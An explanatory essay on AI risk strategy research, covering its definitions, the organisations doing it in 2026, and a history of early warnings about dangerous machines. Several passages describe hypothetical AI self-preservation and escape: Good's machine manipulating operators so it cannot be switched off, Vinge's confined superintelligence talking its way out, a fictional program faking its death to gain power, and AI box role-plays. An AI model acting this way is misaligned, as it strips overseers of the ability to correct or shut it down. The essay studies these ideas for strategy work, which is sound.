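# AI Risk Strategy Research: How It Is Done and Whether It Improves the Outcome of Superintelligence

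## What AI risk strategy research is

AI risk strategy research is the study of which actions, in which order and by whom, would make the arrival of superintelligent AI go better. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about when anybody will. Most of the worry concerns existential risk, which is the risk that humanity goes extinct or survives but permanently loses most of its long-run potential. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's now-closed Global Priorities Institute, lists disempowerment alongside extinction, meaning that AI might take control away from people and leave the future substantially worse than it would have been under human control.

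An intervention is any deliberate effort to change an outcome, such as a law, a technical project, a campaign or a research programme. Interventions against AI risk compete for the same money and people, and some may do harm.

AI risk strategy research tries to work out which ways of reducing the risk from AI would help most. Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend on the problem. It could fund technical safety work, meaning research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or it could pay lobbyists to press for a slowdown in AI development. It could also fund a study of which of these helps more, and hold back the rest of the money until the study is done. That study would be strategy research. The comparison is hard because the options interact. A slowdown might give safety researchers the years they need, or it might bind only the careful developers and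 let careless ones take the lead. Safety work might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI products reliable enough to sell faster. Neither machine learning nor political expertise is enough on its own to settle the question. The study also takes money and months, and it may not produce a clear answer.

### Five kinds of research

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing for Convergence Analysis, a small research organisation, defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They described AI strategy research as the part of this that aims to reduce existential risk from AI. They placed strategy research among five kinds of research. The tactics example in this table is theirs; the other examples apply their categories to AI.

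| Kind | Question | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Is preventing extinction more important than making a surviving civilisation flourish? |
| Strategy | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | Should the next ten million dollars go to technical safety work or to a slowdown? |
| Tactics | Given the plan, how should we carry it out? | How can we foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development? |
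| Informing | What is the world like? | Which companies make the machines that print advanced chips? |
| Improvement | How can we do the other research better? | Which forecasting methods have predicted AI progress most accurately? |

Rozendal and colleagues call values, strategy and tactics research a spine, in which each level builds on the results of the one above it and produces something more specific. Values research yields a goal, strategy research turns the goal into a plan with sub-goals, and tactics research works out how to reach one of the sub-goals. Informing research and improvement research contribute to all three levels.

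People who skip the strategy level still act on a strategy, but they haven't examined it. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of a person who assumes they should respond to anything that seems important by persuading influential people that it matters. This may be right, but few people in a young field have tested such assumptions, and approaching ministers clumsily, or approaching the wrong ones, can make governments take the whole subject less seriously. Facts are also hard to use without a strategy. In another of their examples, someone who learns of a better method for writing genes cannot tell what to do about it without knowing roughly which developments raise the risk and which lower it.

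Rozendal and colleagues also outline "strategic clarity", the state a field would reach once it had finished this work. The field would know who the relevant actors are, what actions it could take, how the future might unfold from those actions, which sequences of actions make good plans, and how to rank those plans. It would also know that it had missed no important consideration, though it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that. In 2019, they thought the study of existential risk had only a basic grasp of each of these.

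### Does the goal come with the question?

The 2019 definition assumes that the researcher already has a goal and is looking for ways to achieve it. Some in the field define AI strategy more broadly. By 2017, the term was used for the study of how humanity should get through the arrival of advanced AI, including the political, economic, military and ethical questions. Under this definition, a strategist may also ask what "getting through" should mean.

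Macrostrategy is a broader term still, covering strategy research about the long-run future as a whole, of which AI is now the largest part. In *Macrostrategy research*, an 80,000 Hours career guide from April 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes people who sketch how an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability once AI systems do the work of improving AI) might play out, look for neglected problems, and argue about priorities among the known ones. They also ask what a good future would be, including which moral theory to judge it by. Rozendal and colleagues would call that last activity values research. They had seen the term macrostrategy used mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that closed in 2024, and took it to mean the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal.

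The disagreement affects what funders can expect. A funder who uses the 2019 definition can ask a strategist to rank options against a stated goal, and can object if the strategist doesn't. A funder who pays for macrostrategy may get an essay on the rights of digital minds, several steps from anything a government could enact, and has no such grounds to object. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the field has no single agreed name. *AI strategy careers*, a guide from about 2022 by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, warns that employers often advertise strategy jobs as "AI governance".

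Much of the early work in any such field is disentanglement, which means splitting a vague problem into narrower questions that other researchers can answer. A researcher who starts with "How will advanced AI arrive, and what should we do about it?" might first ask whether progress will be gradual or sudden, then whether each candidate policy helps in the gradual case, the sudden case or both.

### Where strategy meets technical work and policy

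Dewey (2015), in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, separated strategy from two kinds of technical work. Researchers in technical foresight try to establish what properties superintelligent machines could have. Those in system design try to build reliable machines, or ways of containing unreliable ones. In Dewey's division, strategists study how society as a whole can best reduce the risk of losing control of such systems.

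He also described how each kind of work informs the others. Strategists can tell engineers which technical questions are most likely to be relevant, and engineers can tell strategists which options are feasible. If no one can build a containment system that holds, a plan that depends on containment will fail even if it is politically sound. Some organisations do both jobs. Redwood Research works mainly on controlling and aligning AI systems, but 80,000 Hours lists a post by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as an example of macrostrategy. In it, he sets out plans for handling misaligned AI under different levels of political will.

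BlueDot Impact describes AI policy work as a chain in which strategy and tactics researchers identify high-level goals, policy developers turn them into detailed proposals, advocates persuade decision makers to adopt the proposals, and officials carry them out. For example, if strategists conclude that the United States and China should jointly limit the most dangerous AI development, policy developers must then decide which training runs the agreement covers, who may inspect data centres and what happens to violators. A loophole in the agreement can ruin a sound strategy. Policy developers also pass information back to the strategists, who need to know, for instance, if neither government will admit inspectors.

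The term AI governance covers much of this chain. The Future of Humanity Institute described the governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. Rozendal and colleagues guessed that AI policy corresponds to tactics research, and AI governance to strategy and policy together.

Strategy research has no sharp boundary, even in principle. A single study of how to write a prudent national AI policy can both inform high-level strategy and answer a tactical question. Rozendal and colleagues prefer a broad definition, under which fact-finding counts as strategy research when a strategist needs the facts. BlueDot Impact's list of approaches is similarly broad. It includes monitoring (of the chip supply chain, for example), historical case studies, feasibility checks, technical forecasting, risk assessment, the study of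 scenarios shortly before major advances, strategy development, and macrostrategy. Only strategy development answers the question of what an actor should do overall, and the other approaches supply material for it.

A workable test of whether a question is strategic is to ask what would change if its answer were different. The question is strategic if the foundation would choose a different intervention, and one of tactics or policy design if it would carry out the same intervention differently. Oddly, this test can count a narrow feasibility study as strategic, because a technical finding (for example, that inspectors cannot tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one) can rule out an entire strategy. That is a reason to judge research more by the decisions that depend on it than by how broad its topic sounds.

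### The order of the work

In 2020, Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four components, roughly in the order a researcher should tackle them: mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality, and prioritising between strategies.

Mapping means listing the available interventions and their possible consequences, including the bad ones. For researchers who don't yet know the options, Convergence Analysis suggests starting with what others already do, in this domain and in similar ones, and then looking for options that fall between the known ones, go further than them or take a different direction. For the foundation, research on methods for verifying a slowdown might fall between technical safety work and lobbying, since it is a technical project with a political use. A complete halt would go further than a slowdown. Legal protection for employees who report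 dangers inside AI companies would be a different direction. Researchers need to explore consequences in the same way. For instance, overly dramatic or simplistic outreach to national security officials could make them less likely to listen to the next person who approaches them.

Constructing a strategy means combining interventions and deciding their order. Convergence Analysis advises against evaluating each intervention in isolation. In its biosecurity example, funding doctoral students, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers could achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, and the order also matters. In the foundation's case, lobbying for a treaty may go badly until verification methods exist, and verification research may go unused if nobody lobbies. So the foundation should compare packages of interventions, such as three years of verification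 research followed by a campaign, with an immediate campaign and no research.

Modelling causality means tracing how each package would lead to outcomes that people care about. The model can be a chain of steps described in words, such as lobbying leads to a law, the law slows the leading developers, safety researchers use the extra time, and the risk falls. Writing the steps down shows where the chain could fail. Researchers can also put numbers on the steps, as ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, did for a package of interventions on alternative foods. The usual evidence is the record of similar strategies in the past. No one has been through superintelligence, so researchers have to use analogies for it.

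Prioritising means ranking the packages, usually by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Convergence Analysis thinks the ranking could be extremely valuable because the best strategies are probably far better than typical ones. It reasons by analogy with start-up companies and researchers, where the best far outdo the average. Ranking would help little if the strategies turned out to be about equally good, or if nobody could tell which were better.

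Researchers move back and forth between the components, and some specialise in one. A case from July 2026 shows why the order is loose. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario presented as a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier *AI 2027* was a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario works through events in detail, step by step, so most of the labour went into construction and causal modelling. One reader commented that it leaves out an obvious possibility, that the US government simply takes over the AI companies. If that is right, the mapping was incomplete, and adding detail to the later steps would not fix it.

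Tactics research has the same four components on a smaller scale. For example, someone who wants to recruit AI safety researchers can map the ways of contacting them, combine steps into possible approaches, model their effects and choose one. There is no sharp line between strategy and tactics because every intervention consists of smaller steps.

### Who does it in 2026

Very few people do this work full time. 80,000 Hours guesses that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. BlueDot Impact had earlier reported one expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people worked full time on big-picture AI strategy across all multi-person organisations. The field has probably grown since then, but we can't calculate a growth rate from these figures because both are informal and they count slightly different things.

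The wider effort against AI risk is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts it at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures came from searching for organisations, checking their websites and, for the non-technical ones, guessing what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. A researcher at a Cambridge centre that the count put at 25 said perhaps a quarter of its work belonged there. Another commenter thought the total missed many academics who work on safety outside any safety organisation. Even allowing for large errors, dedicated strategists are a small minority of the people whose work they hope to guide.

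80,000 Hours calls Forethought, a non-profit with its main office in Oxford, the clearest example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy. Forethought had 15 staff, including operations, according to *Operations Associate / Manager*, its job advertisement from the summer of 2026. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026. Forethought's planned topics included the character that companies should give their AI systems, the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power, deals with AI systems that might otherwise act against their developers, and the governance of outer space. Forethought looks for problems that others have not yet worked out, then recruits people and works with funders, companies and policy professionals to put its recommendations into practice.

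The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040*, lists five people who do or direct research and two who handle management and operations. Most of its money comes from one fund and one large individual donor. Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, another job advertisement, describes a team meant to find gaps in the current effort and support early projects that might fill them. 80,000 Hours noted in April 2026 that the team had not yet published anything. Other people spend part of their time on strategy research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, at ACS Research (known for work on how humans might gradually lose influence to AI) and at universities.

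Grantmakers also do strategy research. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the places where a person can do macrostrategy, and both have evaluated Forethought and recommend it to donors. The field is small, and the people who produce, fund and judge strategy research often know one another and sometimes share an employer. An outsider who sees several of these groups agree should ask how independently they reached their view.

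## Early ideas about dangerous machines and the groups that took them up

Mapping, the first component of strategy research, includes finding out what people have already thought of. The timeline in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), written for the discussion forum LessWrong, is a convenient place to start for ideas about dangerous machines. Muehlhauser was then running the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with AI risk. He listed new ideas and arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe from 1863 to 1993, leaving out works that discussed only whether or when machines could think.

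| Year | Author | Form | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | Essay | Machines will replace people as the dominant beings on Earth, so people should destroy them |
| 1921 | Karel Čapek | Play | Robots wipe out humanity |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson | Novelette | Machines harm people by obeying an order to protect them |
| 1948–49 | John von Neumann | Lectures | Machines above a certain complexity can build more complex machines |
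| 1951 | Alan Turing | Radio talk | Thinking machines may soon take control |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | Paper | Machines that design better machines cause an "explosion" |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones; Cade | Novel; non-fiction book | An arms race ends with one ruler |
| 1970 | Good | Paper | Switching the machine off may fail |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz | Article | People can't predict what follows superintelligence |
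| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan | Novel | A self-improving program fakes its own death to gain power in secret |
| 1982 | Good | Paper | A superintelligent machine might solve ethics for us |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Book | Humanity needs AI as protection from other dangers |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Essay | Physical confinement will not hold a superintelligence |

### Replacement and harmful obedience

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, and he proposed destroying every machine immediately. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, also traces the idea of a catastrophe from autonomous machines back to this essay.

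Relinquishment, the usual name for this kind of remedy, means giving up a technology because of the harm it may do. Butler's version would have required Victorian society to give up its industry to prevent a danger that he placed ages away, and any country that kept its machines would have gained power over the rest. Later proposals have been narrower. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, set off a wave of calls to pause AI development. These proposals can also fail if one powerful country or company refuses to join.

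In Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, the danger comes from machines that follow their orders rather than rebel. Told "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", they interfere in every part of people's lives and lobotomise anyone who resists. The theme of harmful obedience is much older than computers. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronicle that runs to 2023, begins with the golem of Chełm, a creature in stories from around 1630 to 1650 that carried out its instructions literally.

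Wording an order more carefully may not solve the problem. In a comment under his timeline, Muehlhauser quoted a 1974 argument by a writer named Versenyi that a rule against harming people is useful only to a robot that knows what harms them, in the long run and in every conceivable situation. Its builders would need almost infinite knowledge to give it that understanding. A robot with the same body and mind as a human would know as much about harm as we do, but it would be much less useful as a robot.

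Versenyi assumed that the builders themselves must put the knowledge into the machine. In 1982 Good suggested that a machine could instead study discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical, and work out general theories from them. The builders would not have to write everything down, but the machine would learn what people call ethical, which may differ from what is good for them.

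### The intelligence explosion and the arms race

Turing (1951) put the idea of a machine takeover to a general audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Von Neumann and Good gave reasons why this might happen quickly. Von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, machines can build more complex ones, and the process can become explosive if someone arranges it properly. Good applied a similar idea to intelligence. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual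 activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

The definition doesn't specify how fast this would go. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits within two years. If each machine instead needs twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, ten redesigns take more than a thousand years. Researchers still disagree about which pattern is closer to the truth.

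Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some people quote the sentence without the condition, which makes Good sound more confident than he was. In 1959 he had written that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Williamson had published a story in 1947 about that aim going wrong.

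The idea of an intelligence explosion also appeared in fiction before Good wrote about it. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), the inhabitants of another planet have a machine work on making a better machine, and it improves itself faster and faster. The timeline omits this story, so the 1959 date it gives is too late for the idea, though perhaps not for the argument.

In 1966 Cade argued that building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, so a government that paid for one would want to use it fully, including for decisions of national policy. Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse, but removing the restrictions would in effect hand the country over to it. Other governments would then have to do the same or accept domination by those that had. Cade expected a single authority to end up ruling the Earth, an outcome that the philosopher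 Nick Bostrom later called a singleton. The argument assumes that machine government would be so much better that no country could do without it, and that rival countries can't agree to hold back.

Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, also has an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In Muehlhauser's summary, one side's computer improves itself enough to take over the planet. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the two computers connect to each other, share what they know and grow powerful together. The difference is a small reason to read the originals before using a survey. A strategist who relied on the first summary might conclude that the danger lies in losing the race, but in the second version each government loses because its machine cooperates with the enemy's.

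### Keeping control of the machine

In 1970 Good explained why being ready to switch off the power might not work as a safeguard. The machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older people who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually imprisoned or executed. At each step people would follow advice that seemed reasonable, or that they no longer had the power to refuse. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

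In the same paper, Good called for an association to study the matter. He thought the repercussions would be so enormous that even a small chance of an early ultraintelligent machine justified starting, and he hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Vinge made a related argument in 1993 against locking the machine away. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. They escape because the masters want their advice, so a machine that nobody consults would be much easier to hold, but there would be little reason to build it. Cade had described the same conflict between safety and usefulness. In his version, rivalry between countries makes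 it worse, because the country that confines its machine most strictly gets the least from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, later tried a version of this with people. In his AI box experiments, he played a confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three of these between March 2002 and August 2005, and in all three the gatekeeper let the AI out. Three role-plays are too few to give a failure rate, and the gatekeepers knew there was no real danger. But the results do suggest that a plan to confine an AI should cover the people who can release it as well as the physical barriers.

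### Asking the machine for help

Two of the later entries present superintelligence as a way to solve problems that people can't. Good wrote in 1982 that philosophers had made little progress on ethics in 2,500 years. He thought nobody could rule out the approach of building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it the philosophical questions. Some researchers have since developed this idea into a plan. His own 1970 paper raises a difficulty with it. If the machine might manipulate its operators, they would need some reason to trust its ethics before they had any ethics of their own to check it against.

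Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought we should develop them quickly anyway. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger and more competent culture can deal with such events better, and the larger events are rarer. He concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

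Moravec's argument is a good reason to develop powerful technology eventually, but whether it is a reason to hurry depends on the size of the other risks. If, for illustration, natural disasters had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, delaying AI by thirty years would add a risk of about thirty in a million. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that, which is a small reduction. Moravec's case would be stronger if engineered diseases or nuclear war made the yearly risk far higher. He also wrote about the survival of "our culture" and thought of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children", so someone who wants people themselves to survive may not accept his argument.

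### Norbert Wiener and the sceptics

Muehlhauser described his timeline as incomplete, and a large omission is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*. The article gave one of the most careful early accounts of how people could lose control of machines. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines.

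Wiener thought machines that learn might not remain under their makers' control, contrary to the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. A checkers program that adjusted its strategy from past games could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. People could probably work out eventually why such a machine did what it did, but they might take far longer than the machine took to act, and so understand it too late to prevent a disaster.

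He applied this to the off switch. A person whose muscles work can still be unable to stand because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are. In the same way, people might have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know when they should. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the survival of the country it was meant to defend. So if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

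Wiener and Good describe different problems with the off switch, which need different interventions. In Wiener's scenario, the operators don't know that they should press it, so slower machines and better monitoring would help. Good's machine tries to stop its operators from pressing it, and might deceive the monitors as well. Wiener also rejected the assumption that using new powers sooner is always better, 28 years before Moravec argued for haste.

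Wiener had been giving such warnings for some time. In a 1949 piece that Vice has quoted, he wrote that every degree of independence we give a machine is a degree of "possible defiance of our wishes". Muehlhauser came close to finding this work, since the passage from Versenyi that he posted was a reply to Wiener's "slave paradox", the problem that people want a servant to be both intelligent and completely obedient. In 2013 Jonah Sinick pointed out on the same forum, in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, how closely the article matched the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

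The timeline omits others too. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in a 1966 passage reprinted in Scientific American that programs would evolve rapidly once they could really improve themselves, and he was unsure whether people could keep control. *Timeline of AI safety* adds the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who described in a 1979 book how hard it would be to match the goals of superintelligent machines to human goals.

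A commenter called Dmytry complained instead that the timeline was cherry-picked because it ignored the many qualified people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, or the idea that AI was dangerous, before 1993. Dmytry replied that people don't bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. Muehlhauser repeated that his timeline stopped in 1993 and asked for any earlier criticism.

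Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program in Wiener's example, answered Wiener in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or follow from them. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later views as an almost paranoid obsession and judged his fears largely unjustified.

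Samuel's first reply doesn't fully answer Wiener's argument. The machine in the bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its programmer told it to, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. The intentions Samuel called "subsidiary" can also be dangerous. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would protect itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

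Samuel's 1981 verdict is better evidence, since two decades of computing had brought large benefits and no loss of control. But the machines he was judging could do only a small part of what people do, so his verdict is weak evidence about superintelligence. Samuel noted that in 1952 Wiener had thought computers fairly harmless because they were much bulkier and simpler than brains. Samuel still held that conclusion in 1981, although the gap had narrowed by then.

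So Dmytry was right that sceptics existed. He was also right that their silence would have proved little, because Wiener reported in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines, and probably few of them published their reasons.

### Other weaknesses of the timeline

Three of the thirteen entries rest on fiction alone, and a fourth pairs a novel with a non-fiction book. A story can show that someone had an idea by a certain date, but it isn't evidence that the events are likely, although Muehlhauser called the arms race in *Colossus* a particularly likely scenario. Beard and Torres note that writers choose disasters that readers will find engaging, and they quote Bostrom's warning that this can make boring scenarios seem too far-fetched to take seriously. But fiction influenced many researchers early in their lives, so a history without it would miss the source of some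 of their assumptions. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and existential safety, presents the modern problem of making AI act on someone's values as a refinement of fears found in *Frankenstein*, Asimov and Butler.

Muehlhauser selected works for his timeline by novelty and ignored influence. When a commenter suggested adding *The Terminator*, the 1984 film that most people think of when they hear about AI risk, he asked which important new ideas it had contributed. This is a reasonable rule for a history of ideas, but it means researchers can't use the timeline to learn which ideas reached the public or the people building AI.

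He also sorted old works under new labels, several of which came from a book that Bostrom had not yet published. This makes the old works look closer to current thinking than they were. He presents Good's 1970 paper as an early warning about "pointless" machine goals. Good did say that a world of machines without consciousness would be pointless, but he put its value at zero and preferred that to the negative value of many human societies, where most people had lived in misery. Few people who now cite Good as a forerunner would share that preference.

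### Did the survey help anyone decide?

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, doubted that the post was worth the time. He wrote that most readers had no strong interest in history for its own sake, and that knowing who first had an idea did little to show what people should do now.

Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He thought the history could reduce hero worship by showing how many people had contributed, and could help predict how often people reach these conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but he hadn't found one.

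At least one reader reported the first benefit, saying that the companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far*, had cut his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent. Others thought the post encouraged hero worship because it described living colleagues in the tone of a school history book.

The timeline is less useful for judging independence, since it doesn't record who had read whom. Good wrote three of the thirteen entries and Turing wrote another, and the two had worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Wiener cited Butler. Cade and Jones may have reached the same idea separately in 1966, but both were writing during the Cold War. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the risks of AI in a 2004 book, is a better example of independence. The Singularity Institute's staff later judged that he had worked independently of Bostrom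 and Yudkowsky, and that much of his analysis agreed with theirs.

Muehlhauser had already read widely, so a survey was likely to teach him fewer new ideas than it would teach a newcomer. His search also missed Wiener, whose argument that people react too slowly differs from anything in the timeline.

Wei Dai's objection is strongest against a bare list of who said what first. Old arguments are more useful when they bear on a decision. For example, if a foundation is thinking of paying for research on confining AI systems, Cade and Vinge give it good reason to ask applicants how the system will stay useful while it is confined and what happens if a competitor doesn't confine theirs. Finding such questions takes only a few days of reading, though the reading won't show the foundation how likely any of the dangers are.

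### From a mailing list to research institutes

Muehlhauser stopped at 1993 because interest in the subject grew quickly after that. Much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson took part. They and others discussed Friendly AI (designed to pursue what is good for people), Oracle AI (which would only answer questions) and Nanny AI (which would watch over the world and delay anything more powerful). Hanson expected a slower, more gradual intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did.

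Historians will find it hard to work out who on the list thought of which ideas, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser dated the first public messages to 1998, but Wei Dai found some from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and Muehlhauser accepted that he had probably got the year wrong.

In July 2000, thirty years after Good asked for an association, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders planned to build the machine themselves. In 2007 the institute shifted its mission towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI, whoever built it. For years it did little more than support Yudkowsky's research, with early money from the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. In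 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

In 1997, Bostrom proposed that some philosophers should specialise in predicting the future and working out how to steer it, with superintelligence as one of their subjects. In 2005 he became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied many kinds of existential risk and gave the subject a place in a respected university. In early 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute were the only major research institutes that concentrated on existential risk.

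The timeline was part of *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*, a series that Muehlhauser began that March. The series was about which interventions deserved priority, which kinds of technology to encourage first, and which open problems were safe to discuss in public. *AI: The Problem with Solutions*, from the same year, discusses how to reduce the risk of an arms race and whether teaching people to be more rational or benevolent would help. It recommends giving money to the two institutes and persuading researchers, philanthropists and promising young people to take AI safety seriously. Those recommendations may have been right, but a donor should have wanted an outside opinion, because they came from members of the field and favoured its own organisations.

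Some of the questions from 2012 look odd today, but they make sense if a small group of well-meaning people might build the first superintelligence. People at a workshop the year before had wondered whether researchers could build Friendly AI on a floating settlement at sea, and how much a team would need to spend on security. Another question in the series was how anyone could be sure that such a team would be altruistic.

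Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) organised much of what the two institutes had worked out over the previous decade, published and unpublished, and brought these ideas to a far larger audience. AI Impacts, a group started the same year, looked for evidence on narrower questions. It collected past cases of people acting early against a risk, to help judge whether early work on AI could succeed. It also studied companies and governments as examples of things that routinely outperform individual people and that people still try to control. A historian or an economist could make progress on these questions without first accepting the whole theory.

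The field also came to depend less on transhumanist donors. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on AI and other security risks. Beard and Torres see a similar shift across the study of existential risk. They describe a first wave with a transhumanist outlook, a second that grew out of the effective altruism movement after 2009 and aimed to create as much value as possible over the long run, and a third that draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They add that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones, and that many scholars have moved between them.

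Some researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute began studying how governments, companies and international bodies would handle advanced AI. Their group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which later left Oxford University and continued independently. Governments had taken up the issue by November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit and 28 countries signed a declaration there.

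Since the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute closed, much of the work they did in Oxford has moved to non-profits such as Forethought. These non-profits can choose their topics more freely than a university department, but they rely more directly on a few donors.

Forethought's work on the character of companies' AI systems and the AI Futures Project's scenarios of American and Chinese policy both assume that someone other than the researchers will build superintelligence. In 2000, the founders of the Singularity Institute planned to build it themselves. In Cade's 1966 book, only a major national effort can build the machine, and no government dares to fall behind. The book is closer to the questions researchers ask in 2026 than the institute's first plan was.

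## Choosing questions and finding considerations that reverse a conclusion

Nobody can directly research a goal like "make superintelligence go well," so researchers have to turn it into answerable questions and decide which ones are worth months of work. In the early years, they mostly made lists of these questions.

Muehlhauser listed 13 questions about AI risk strategy in 2011. Participants in a workshop that year suggested others, which he and Anna Salamon published in 2013. His list for the series *AI Risk & Opportunity* drew on both sets and had 25 questions, in no particular order.

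Some of the 25 questions were too broad for anyone to answer directly. Number 7, "Which interventions should we prioritize?", is the problem the whole field is working on. Others, such as number 17 on a Friendly AI team's spending on security, were narrow but assumed a particular future.

| Question from the list | State in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How can the field attract more money and people? | Partly answered | The field now has far more of both |
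| Can anyone copy human minds into computers without the work turning into brain-like AI? | Overtaken | Language models became powerful without any copying of brains |
| How can we be sure that a Friendly AI team will be altruistic? | Overtaken | Large companies lead the development |
| Is any AI that only answers questions both safe and feasible? | Partly overtaken | Companies built systems that answer questions, then let them act for their users |
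| How sudden will the intelligence explosion be? | Open | Researchers have better data and still disagree |
| Which problems must people solve, and which can they leave to AI? | Open | Researchers have proposed tests, but there is no superintelligence to try them on |
| How hard is it to stabilise the world so that safety work can go slowly? | Open | The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes one way, which nobody has tried |

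Events have made more of these questions obsolete than research has answered, but similar questions have replaced the obsolete ones. The altruism of a Friendly AI team, for example, is no longer a live issue, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends helping the more responsible politicians and company heads be in charge when superintelligence arrives.

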